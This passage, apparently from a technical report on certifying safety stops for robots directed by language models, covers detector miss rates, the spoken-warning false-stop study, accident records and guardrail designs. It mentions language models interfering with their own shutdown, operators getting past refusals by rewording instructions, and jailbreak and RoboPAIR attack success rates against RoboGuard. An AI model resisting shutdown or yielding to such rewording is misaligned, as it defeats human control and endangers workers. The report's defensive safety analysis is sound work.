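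Most of the tests above use short exchanges, whereas an operator may work with the same robot for a whole shift. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid near people. The model receives its safety rules only once, at the start. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is within a metre. A separate monitor checks compliance using measured distances rather than the model's reports of its own actions.

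Rules with numerical limits, such as a speed limit, are easy to score this way. The benchmark's description contrasts them with rules such as not handing over a tool blade-first, which depend on meaning that no single sensor measures. A fixed program could enforce the speed limit, so an assessor should concentrate on rules like the blade rule and test them both at the start and late in a long session.

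## Experiments on stops triggered by learned perception or speech

A light curtain stops the furnace arm when anything breaks its beams, whether a person or a cart. Some manufacturers want to replace light curtains with cameras and a *learned person detector*, a neural network trained to recognise people in images. A robot with a microphone can also stop when a language model receives a spoken warning. With either method, the robot can fail to stop when it should, even though all its hardware is working.

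### Missed images and missed people

Developers usually count a detector's misses per image, but an assessor needs the miss rate per encounter, which is the share of people entering the danger zone who do not trigger a stop in time.

Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of images, and the camera takes ten images before she can reach the arm. The arm stops if the detector recognises her in any of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if every miss involves one type of heat-protective suit, worn by one worker in a hundred, the detector misses that worker in all ten images, so the miss rate per encounter is still 1%.

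Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of people whom the detector misses in every image, and r the miss rate per image for everyone else. After n images:

share of encounters missed = s + (1 − s)rⁿ

The second term soon vanishes as n grows, but s remains.

| Cause of the misses | Missed in one image | Missed in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between images | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
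| Half chance, half clothing or pose | 1% | 0.5% |
| Clothing or pose that lasts for the whole encounter | 1% | 1% |

A faster camera therefore doesn't solve the problem. A second camera at another angle helps if a box hides the person from one side, but it helps less with a suit, which looks much the same from every side.

The same applies to testing. As with repeated instructions, 3,000 images of 30 people count as only 30 trials when a tester estimates s.

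### A measured miss rate

Few published miss rates exist for detectors meant to stop industrial robots. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in which three ceiling cameras monitor a robot arm. The arm should stop when a person comes near but keep working when a driverless vehicle passes.

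The detector missed 1,897 (25%) of the 7,532 people labelled in the 2,520 test images. The images included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the miss rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The target was PL b, for which Kurzidem and colleagues use a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculate that nine images in a row would be enough, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They add that this works only if the misses are independent, and their results suggest they are not. The detector had trouble with people hidden behind a box they were carrying, in unusual poses or in unusual clothing, such as a fire protection suit. Nine images take 0.3 seconds at 30 images per second, but someone tying a shoe stays bent over for much longer, and a foundry worker may wear protective clothing for the whole shift.

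The calculation also compares a probability per encounter with a limit per hour. If ten people entered the zone every hour, even independent misses would give 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which meets only PL a.

Kurzidem and colleagues added a motion detector that uses no machine learning, as a fallback for people the neural network misses. It should detect a worker in a protective suit walking towards the arm, but it may not detect one standing still beside the arm. It could also react to the driverless vehicles, which would bring back the false stops that the neural network is meant to avoid. The researchers left evaluating such remedies to the next round of development.

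They also recommend robustness requirements, since a test set can never be large enough. One such requirement is that very slight image noise must not add more than 0.01% new errors. A tester can check this easily, but a detector could meet the requirement and still miss everyone in a protective suit.

### What assessors have certified

Assessors have certified many sensors that protect people. For example, exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers an ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair. It defines the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone and bringing the machine to a safe state. The sensor is rated SIL 2 and PL d, with a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The certificate also names the hardware and software versions and makes the safety manual a mandatory part of the certification.

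A sensor that detects any large enough object doesn't have to distinguish a person from a crate. A certificate for a learned detector would also need to cover the recognition of people, including the clothing, poses and lighting for which the stated level holds.

One product may already have such a certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people and stop machines. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade paper, attributes the certification to TÜV. Neither account specifies whether the assessors examined how often the neural network misses people or only the electronics and conventional software around it. Finding out would require the certificate and the assessment report. Even if the certificate covers recognition, SIL 1 is one level below the default ISO 10218 sets for a protective stop.

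Other certificates provide less evidence about recognition. LUIS, a vehicle camera maker, says the German accident insurer for the construction industry certified the company's AI camera in March 2025. The insurer used its own testing principles for construction machines, and an assessor can't convert the result into a SIL or PL. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* reports that a whole robot was certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Those standards cover the robot and its control system, so the certification doesn't by itself show that anyone assessed a learned detector.

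### NVIDIA Halos and Agility's person detector

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026. It combines a robot computer called IGX Thor, safety software and the inspection laboratory described earlier. A robot maker can run a person detector on the computer. The computer's "safety island", a group of processors with its own power supply and clock, monitors the rest of the chip for faults.

In its product brief, NVIDIA describes the development process as compliant with the car standard ISO 26262, but only "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. For random hardware faults, it describes the chip as compatible up to SIL 2 and the safety island up to SIL 3. "Compatible" is a weaker claim than "certified", and the brief cites a TÜV Rheinland inspection report rather than a certificate.

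NVIDIA's statements about outside assessment also differ. Its launch post claims that assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland confirm compliance for both cars and robots. But the announcement reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* says TÜV Rheinland is still inspecting the computer, the software and the sensor connection for "certification readiness". The certification it mentions covers the core software under the car standard. An assessor should rely on the more cautious account until there is a certificate for robots.

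The laboratory's inspections don't establish the detector's miss rate. ANAB (2025), the American body that accredited the laboratory, defines the scope of the laboratory's functional safety work as reviewing documents for conformity with NVIDIA's own requirements for IGX, which are based on IEC 61508. A positive result is still useful because it shows that a robot maker has documented its compliance with those requirements.

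The forklift system that TÜV Rheinland inspected was only a "safety concept", according to NVIDIA's *Robot Safety*. A concept can be sound even if the detector a company later installs is poor.

Most of this evidence concerns the computer. The safety island might catch a memory fault that could make a detector miss someone, but it would not catch the detector missing a worker in a protective suit when every part of the chip is working.

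Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that every Digit deployed so far works behind physical barriers. The fifth generation is meant to work without them and keep a safe distance from people, using an onboard person detector that runs on IGX Thor. According to GamesBeat, Agility and NVIDIA will check the robot's safety software and AI components in NVIDIA's laboratory "before final third-party certification", so the detector's certification was still only planned when Halos launched.

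On *PROTECT*, the project page for the prototype with the ceiling cameras, Fraunhofer IKS asks certification bodies for feedback because the safety of AI components "remains an open issue". A project at RPTU, a university in Rhineland-Palatinate, Germany, is still developing a certification procedure for humanoids that work directly beside people.

### Stops triggered by a spoken warning

A colleague who sees someone in danger may shout before she can reach an emergency stop button. A language model that receives a transcript of the microphone audio can stop the robot in response, but it can also stop the robot because of a false warning.

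*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measured both errors in a simulation at the University of Haifa. An LLM controlled a household robot. For each decision, the model received a picture of the room, an audio transcript, the conversation so far and the current task, then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. In some trials, the transcript contained a false warning.

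The researchers tested four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL) with seven sets of instructions on how to treat audio. The table shows the models' average results in trials with the five false warnings that caused the most stops. In a hard stop, the robot halts completely. The last column also includes trials in which the model raised a false alert or just acknowledged the warning and waited.

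| Instructions to the model | False hard stops | All disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 67.6% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 30.6% | 50% |
| Become cautious but make no hard stop | 24.2% | 53% |
| Reason through four steps first | 22.0% | 42% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 41% |
| Require several signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 41% |

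The best instructions reduced false hard stops from 67.6% to 9.1%, but total disruption fell only from 72% to 41%. In many trials, the robot no longer halted but still did not continue its task.

The models behind these averages also differed widely. With the best instructions, Gemini made no false hard stops, Qwen made them in 6% of trials, and InternVL in 30%. Qwen's total disruption was still 87%, but false warnings caused only part of this, because Qwen also waited in many trials that had no warning. The study's figures for disruption without a warning reach about 60% with some instructions.

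When instructed to distrust all audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5 Nano responded to only 0.6%, but an assessor who counted only false hard stops would have rated it the best of the four because it had the lowest rate, 1.7%.

The instructions can't fully solve this problem. If a true and a false warning produce the same transcript, and nothing else in the input differs, the model can't tell them apart, just as it can't judge identical commands without knowing the machine's state. New instructions can make it stop more or less often, but the change affects true and false warnings alike. To distinguish them, the model needs more information, such as a temperature reading or a reliable record of who spoke.

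This also explains why restricting the model to registered voices helped so little. The model received only text, which doesn't show who was speaking. Separate software would have to check the voice before the transcript reached the model.

Steinberg and Gal report that every instruction set that reduced false stops also weakened the response to genuine hazards. The set with the fewest false stops could fail when a colleague in a hurry shouts only once.

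They also tested a version of Qwen from which other developers had removed much of the safety training. It made false hard stops about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8% across all the warnings), so the tendency to stop probably comes from following instructions in general. Removing the safety training does not solve the problem, because the altered model disrupted its task in most trials even without a warning and responded to no genuine hazards.

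The study used computer-generated pictures of household scenes and no physical robot, so the percentages may not carry over to a noisy foundry. Steinberg and Gal tested only defences written into the instructions, not the voice checks, separate classifiers and hardware interlocks they recommend. Newer or larger models may do better, though not when the true and false inputs are identical.

In the furnace cell, the designer could use a simple recogniser that detects one agreed stop word and signals the safety controller directly, without a language model. Anyone could then stop the arm without cause, as they already can with the red button. The recogniser would miss some shouts because of furnace noise, so the cell would still need the button and the light curtain.

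### Balancing missed and false stops

Both kinds of trigger involve a choice between two errors with very different costs.

| | The robot stops | The robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in danger | Correct stop: some lost production | Missed stop: possible injury or death |
| Nobody is in danger | False stop: lost production, perhaps a dropped load, and less trust in the safeguard | Correct: no cost |

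A single accuracy figure can combine errors that differ in how dangerous they are. In their bachelor's thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) trained a neural network to decide who may enter a hazardous area. The best version reached 97% accuracy on a small set of images from a controlled setting. They point out that letting in an unauthorised person is a safety risk, while turning away an authorised one is only an inconvenience. A system with 97% accuracy would therefore be far more dangerous if all its errors let unauthorised people in than if they all kept authorised people out.

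A detector usually gives each image a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the robot stops. Suppose the score is the true probability p that someone is in danger. If M is the cost of a missed stop and F the cost of a false one, stopping has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed stop does 10,000 times as much harm as a false one, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a stop is needed is above about 0.01%. A detector's score may be far from the true probability, so the designer has to check it against measured results.

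An assessor would require the rate of missed stops to meet the required PL or SIL before the designer weighs costs. Among the settings that meet it, the designer can then choose the one with the fewest false stops. If no setting gives acceptable rates of both, the designer needs a better detector or a different safeguard.

False stops can be frequent even if each image is very unlikely to cause one. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the detector reports a person who isn't there in one image out of 10,000, the arm stops falsely about 29 times per shift. If people actually enter the arm's area only four times per shift, nearly nine stops out of ten are false, and workers may well disable the detector.

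The designer could require two positive images in a row before the arm stops. This would remove nearly all false stops that come from chance differences between images, but it would delay every stop by a tenth of a second and cause more missed stops. It also wouldn't prevent false stops caused by a jacket on a hook that looks like a person in every image.

A light curtain avoids much of this difficulty by triggering a stop for anything that crosses it. Stopping for carts reduces production, but because the curtain doesn't distinguish people from carts, it can't let a person through by confusing the two. The main benefit of a learned detector is that it lets carts through, so an assessor should concentrate on cases where it might misclassify a person as a cart.

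### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

In some tests, language models have interfered with their own shutdown. The stop path, from the light curtain or button to the contactors, therefore must not include anything the model can alter.

This rules out sending the stop signal through the model, and also letting the model change a speed limit, the boundary of a protected zone or the program that receives the stop signal. A model that can edit files or run commands on the robot's computer might make such a change while carrying out an ordinary instruction. For example, if an operator asks it to get rid of a recurring error message, it might delete the check that produces the message.

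Agility Robotics' Digit robot shows how a maker can separate the stop from the main computer. Digit relied at first on a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on the robot itself. This controller can intervene when the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Digit can now come to a controlled stop before it loses power, even when communication fails. The safety controller is independent only if the main computer can't change the controller's program or settings.

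The Siemens test robot lacked this separation, because the software that received the stop command ran on the robot's ordinary onboard computer. Any language model that shared that computer and had permission to run commands could alter the last part of the stop path.

Designers can still let a language model or learned detector request a stop. The safety controller should accept that request but ignore any request from the model to reset a stop, widen a zone or raise a speed limit. The forklift concept goes further, because it lets a learned detector help switch off a safeguard.

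The assessor can test whether the stop path is separate from the model by giving the model all the permissions it will have in service and instructing it to change each setting on that path. Every attempt should fail because the model has no access to the setting. If an attempt fails only because the model refuses, the stop still depends on the model.

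## Accidents, defeated safeguards and other field evidence

Accident records can reveal situations that no tester thought of, such as a worker climbing onto a robot to look for his tools. They are less useful for estimating how often safeguards fail, because the people who wrote them seldom noted whether a safeguard was present, broken or switched off.

### Deaths and injuries in American records

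*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) confirmed 41 deaths after a search of the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved a robot that was fixed in place, and 32 involved a robot that made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of these it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs are often short, so people may be tempted to skip the shutdown.

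The descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain in only ten cases. Some of the other 31 robots may also have had a fence that the writer left out, so Layne treats such shares as lower bounds. The descriptions of the ten cases don't show whether a safeguard failed or the worker went past it on purpose.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne counted over a longer period. The two counts may have used different definitions of a robot-related death, and Layne thinks the keyword search probably missed some cases.

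Injuries are far more common than deaths. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims to Ohio's state insurer. About 85% of them involved at most a week off work, and one led to death benefits. Many of the claims had little to do with a stop, since 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips.

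Reviewers tried to establish from each description whether the robot was in a cage and had power:

| | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a cage | 13.9% | 31.2% | 54.8% |
| Robot had power | 48.5% | 18.8% | 32.7% |

In 150 claims, someone was hurt even though the robot was in a cage. The descriptions were only one to three sentences long, so they rarely explain how. The reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", but they based this on tasks such as assembly and welding, which doesn't show that the manufacturers had designed these robots to work without fences.

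The federal government gives more attention to the most serious injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen's *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyses 77 robot-related incidents that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. It concludes that workplaces need guards, as well as collision avoidance that detects individual hands and feet, and recommends measures to limit finger amputations after contact. Assessors should therefore test whether a learned person detector recognises a hand reaching around a machine when the rest of the body is out of view.

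### Robots that were only standing still

The death most like an accident in the furnace cell happened at a die-casting plant in 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes how a hydraulic robot pinned an operator against a "safety pole". The operator had 15 years' experience, and many considered him among the most skilled with the plant's two robots. According to Layne, he had entered the cell without shutting off the power.

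The CDC (1985), the American public health agency, judged that the barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. It added that the workers did not seem to realise that the robot could crush someone against the pole. More training in operating the robot would probably not have saved the victim, but an interlock on the entrance might have.

The CDC considered this the first documented robot death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm at a car plant hit a worker and continued its task for another 30 minutes before anyone found him. The agency responsible for investigating such deaths apparently still had no record of the 1979 death more than five years later.

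Layne summarises three later investigations:

- In Nebraska, something tripped a light sensor by accident, and a robotic platform then hit the operator.
- In Michigan, an injection moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for his tools.
- In Washington State, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed him.

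In each case the robot still had power. The usual precaution is *lockout*, in which a worker switches off the power and locks the switch with a personal padlock so that nobody else can turn it back on.

These accidents suggest that assessors should test restarts as carefully as stops. If debris had stopped the forklift, removing the debris may have removed the only thing keeping the forklift still. A tester can block a vehicle's sensor, clear it by hand and check that the vehicle waits for a separate command before moving. The tester should also check where the controls are, because one of the Ohio claims came from a worker whose hand was run over when he reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch.

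A language-driven robot may stand still because it has refused an instruction, is waiting for an answer, or needs several more seconds for the model to choose an action. In all three cases, it looks the same as a robot without power. A light that shows whether the robot can still move would help, but only lockout protects someone who has to reach inside.

### How false stops become missing stops

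People also defeat safeguards on purpose. In 2006, the federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV published a survey estimating that people defeated about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or for certain tasks. The survey linked roughly a quarter of machine accidents to this. The figures are two decades old and based on respondents' estimates, so they can't be applied to a particular robot cell today. But even if the true share of defeated devices were only a quarter of the estimate, it would be far higher than the failure probabilities in a reliability calculation.

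Workers usually gain something from defeating a safeguard. The job may go faster, or they may need the guard open to set up the machine or diagnose a fault. They may also want to avoid false stops. Suppose dust on the furnace cell's light curtain stops the arm five times in a shift, and each restart takes four minutes. An operator who connects a wire across the curtain's output saves 20 minutes. He may intend to remove the wire after someone has cleaned the curtain, but once the false stops end, nothing reminds him to do it.

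Bypassing can matter more than the quality of the circuit. If workers bypass the curtain in one shift out of 20, and people enter the cell equally often in every shift, the curtain is inactive for 5% of entries, compared with the 0.4% calculated earlier for a broken circuit at the upper limit of PL d. The true gap is probably wider, because people often bypass a curtain when they want to go in.

A refusal is easier to defeat than a physical safeguard because it takes no tools. Operators can learn how to get past correct refusals by working around false ones. Suppose the model wrongly refuses to pick up a cold casting, and the operator discovers that adding "it has cooled down" makes it comply. This is harmless with the cold casting, but the same phrase may also work on a hot one, and the operator can pass it on to the next shift.

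An operator who gets around a robot's refusal by rewording the instruction leaves a trace only in the instruction log, whereas an inspector can find a wire across a light curtain's output. The manufacturer could search the logs for refusals followed immediately by a reworded instruction that succeeded. In some of these cases the operator would have corrected a mistake, and in others defeated a safeguard. Someone who knows the robot cell would have to tell them apart.

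Stricter rules against bypassing safeguards won't help much if people can't do their jobs without bypassing them. Designers can remove part of the motive by providing a permitted way to do the work, such as a maintenance mode in which the arm moves slowly and only while someone holds an enabling switch. For the refusal, the equivalent would be to let the operator measure the casting's temperature with a thermometer instead of trying to persuade the model.

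### The Cruise collision

A robot can also stop correctly and then make a dangerous movement. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had classed the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane. Leaving the lane is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but with a person under the taxi, the safe state was to stay where it was.

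The brakes did what the software commanded. A fault tree with the top event "the car does not stop for a pedestrian" would have missed the second movement, and so would a test that ended when the car stopped.

The same problem could arise in the furnace cell. After a refusal mid-task, the back-up routine moves the hot casting to the rack. This is right if the walkway is merely occupied, but if the arm has already trapped someone against the bench, the routine would drag the person along. The specification must therefore state when the arm stays still even while holding a casting, and give rescuers a way to free the person without commanding the arm through the language model.

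California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. The case also shows the risk of relying on companies' own incident reports. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation.

### Humanoid mishaps and the Figure lawsuit

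Little is known about accidents with humanoids. In mid-2026, Mint described two mishaps from widely shared videos. In one, a humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and in the other, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. No investigation accompanied either account, so it is unclear whether a stop failed, came too late or was never attempted.

Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids work near people yet and manufacturers can only know about incidents that somebody records.

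A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, concerns in part whether the company recorded them. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. While at Figure, he had announced its plan for a centre to develop safety standards for humanoids, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

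Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes at length from Gruendel's complaint against Figure. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident reporting when he arrived. In July 2025 he measured how hard the robot could hit and calculated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

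Gruendel also alleges that Figure first cooperated with his work on an emergency stop and then largely abandoned it. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, describes the dispute as one about certification. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and complained that Figure had discontinued its certification work. The difference matters to an assessor because an uncertified emergency stop is better than none. The complaint also alleges that a separate safety feature was removed because of its appearance.

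Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel says the company gave him a raise the day after the impact tests and cited a "change in direction" when it dismissed him on 2 September. No court had ruled on either account when these articles appeared, so the court record is worth checking before relying on them.

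Even if all the allegations are true, a better emergency stop would probably not have prevented the punch, because nobody can press a button in the fraction of a second before a robot's fist lands. Keeping people out of the robot's reach would have prevented it, and Gruendel says he asked for that too.

### Why the records do not give rates

A single well-documented accident is enough to show that a hazard exists. Engineers can add the hazard to the fault tree, and testers can try to reproduce it. To estimate how often such accidents will happen, they also need to know how many robots were running, for how long, and how often people were in danger.

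Robot-related claims in Ohio manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Claims per worker would have fallen by 83% if the number of workers near robots had doubled over the period, but by only 32% if it had halved. The state insurer also doesn't cover most very large employers, so many of the biggest robot users may be missing from both counts.

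Injury records also leave out most demands on a safety function. They include the occasions when a light curtain failed to protect someone, but not the thousands of times it stopped the arm in time. A safety controller could log these stops. Without such a log, an assessor can't tell whether ten accidents represent one failure in a hundred demands or one in a million.

Missed refusals are even harder to find. The injury classification in Layne's data had no separate code for robots, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering one. Investigators in Washington State also search for robot injuries by keyword, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* argues that a standard classification would help. If a language-driven robot handed someone a hot casting, these records would probably list the burn but not the instruction or the model's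 reply.

A wrongful refusal, such as a robot refusing to move a cold casting, would normally not appear in injury records because nobody is hurt. Public databases of AI incidents accept a wider range of cases, but they depend largely on news reports, and a refusal in a foundry is unlikely to make the news. The lack of reported refusal failures is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

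## What certifying a language-driven refusal would require

An assessor can most easily accept a design in which the language model only proposes actions and a separate, conventional safety system permits or stops them. If that system prevents the harm whatever the model proposes, the assessor can examine it like any other safety stop system and largely ignore the model. This works for a refusal only if designers can express the hazard as a condition that sensors can measure.

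### A fixed rule outside the model

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a small example for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software steers this robot, but the safety system would work the same way if a language model chose the route:

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. If the distance is below 5 centimetres, a small separate program requests a stop.
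3. Another program, placed between the navigation software and the motors, replaces every speed command with zero while the request lasts.

The stop program contains a single rule, so the researchers could use *model checking* on it, in which software explores every possible run of a program. They proved that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. A second proof covers a simplified version of the program that replaces the speed commands. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit, including when the researchers moved obstacles while it was driving.

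An assessor would need more than these proofs. Their "eventually" sets no time limit, because the checking tool can't express one. Delay matters because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Both systems also ran on the same computer and used the same scanner, so one fault could disable both. The robot starts moving again as soon as the stop requests cease, without a manual reset. Benjumea and colleagues add that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped next to a hazard. The rule is simple enough that engineers could fix most of these problems with safety-rated parts and a manual reset.

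### A rule that a language model helps to write

A language model can also contribute during design and have no role once the robot is running. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, prompted a model to interpret ISO 13849-1 and extract quantities such as speeds, delays and braking distances. The result is a condition that engineers check and fixed software then applies:

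d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here d is the distance between a person and the robot, v the highest speed at which they approach each other, T the delay between the camera image and the stop signal, and b the robot's braking distance.

Two identical computer boards each process camera images, locate people and calculate their distance d from the robot. If someone comes too close, the robot makes a category 1 stop. Each board also monitors the other's voltage and regular status messages, and keeps working during the roughly 40 seconds the other takes to restart.

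In tests of 10,000 cycles, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and never exceeded 58. When the researchers injected faults, the boards detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38, but took two seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A walking person covers 3.2 metres in that time, and the other board can protect them only if it has a working camera with a view of the same area.

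Huang and colleagues aim for Category 3 and PL d but do not claim certification. They measured delays and fault detection, but not how often the detector misses a person. That miss rate matters more than the delay, because two boards running the same detector would probably both miss a worker in an unusual protective suit.

The condition also needs correcting. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly to a halt in half a second. The arm's braking distance is 0.25 metres, and the condition requires 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53 metres. But the person walks 0.8 metres while the arm is braking, so the true minimum distance is about 1.2 metres. The formula in ISO 13855 avoids this error by multiplying the person's speed by the whole stopping time. A language model can save engineers some reading, but they still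 have to derive the safety condition independently.

### Rules that a language model writes while the robot works

A fixed list of rules can't cover an office or a home whose contents change every day. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a checker that generates specific rules from the robot's surroundings:

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes the actions the robot can take.
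2. The robot builds a map that lists areas, objects and people.
3. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies the general rules to the map. For example, it might produce a logical formula that forbids driving to an area where a person is standing.
4. Fixed software compares the planned actions with the formulas and replaces the plan if they conflict.

The researchers prove that the plan from step 4 always complies with the formulas. The proof does not cover step 3, so if the second model omits a rule, the software will approve dangerous plans that break it.

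RoboGuard was tested in simulation on seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each. Some of the instructions were *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. The program RoboPAIR searches for such wordings automatically.

| Type of instruction | Attacks that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
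| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR attacks always succeeded without RoboGuard. With RoboGuard, none of the 35 attack instructions succeeded, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. These are good results for a research prototype, but even if the trials were independent, they would be compatible with an 8% success rate for attacks and wrongful refusal of 26% of safe tasks. The 35 instructions were rewordings of only seven tasks, so the trials were probably not independent.

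RoboGuard's protection depends on how well the second model writes rules. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Some failures involved objects whose danger depends on their use, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon. The map also has to be accurate, because RoboGuard writes no rule to protect a person who isn't on it.

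SafeGate gives the language model a narrower job. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, have a model list a command's hazards under twelve headings. Software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, with conditions for preventing it. A fixed program makes the decision:

- It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
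- It asks a question if essential information is missing, such as the user's age group.
- It refers the command to a person if no template fits a listed hazard.
- Otherwise, it authorises the command and monitors the template's conditions while the robot works.

In tests that included 230 commands, Obi and colleagues found that SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands and still accepted most harmless ones. An assessor could easily verify the fixed program. The difficulty is its last rule, which authorises a command when no template applies, as happens if the model fails to list a hazard. Users can also add templates, so the assessor should ask who has permission to do so.

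### Two refusals compared

Consider two rules: "Do not raise the speed while something interrupts the light curtain" and "Do not hand a knife to a small child."

The speed rule depends on two inputs, a curtain signal that is either on or off and a speed that the controller measures. An engineer can write the rule as one line of a safety program and test it in an afternoon. The safety controller blocks the higher speed regardless of how the operator words the request or how the language model answers.

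No standard sensor detects "knife", "hand over" or "small child", but designers can replace parts of the knife rule with limits on quantities that sensors can measure. The limits in this table are only examples.

| Part of the rule | Measured substitute | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a knife | A switch in each slot of the knife holder | Misses a knife that somebody left on the table |
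| The person is a small child | Anyone less than 1.4 metres above the floor | Misses a child on a chair, and counts a seated adult as a child |
| The robot hands it over | The blade stays at least 1 metre from any such person | Misses a knife put down for a child to find later |
| The request would have this result | None | "Leave it where Tim can get it" |

Kim and colleagues describe a similar case in which a child approaches a household robot carrying a hot pan. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In their design, the robot slows down, stays 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, and puts the pan down farther away. A conventional controller can enforce the distance, but the system must first recognise that the pan is hot and the person is a child.

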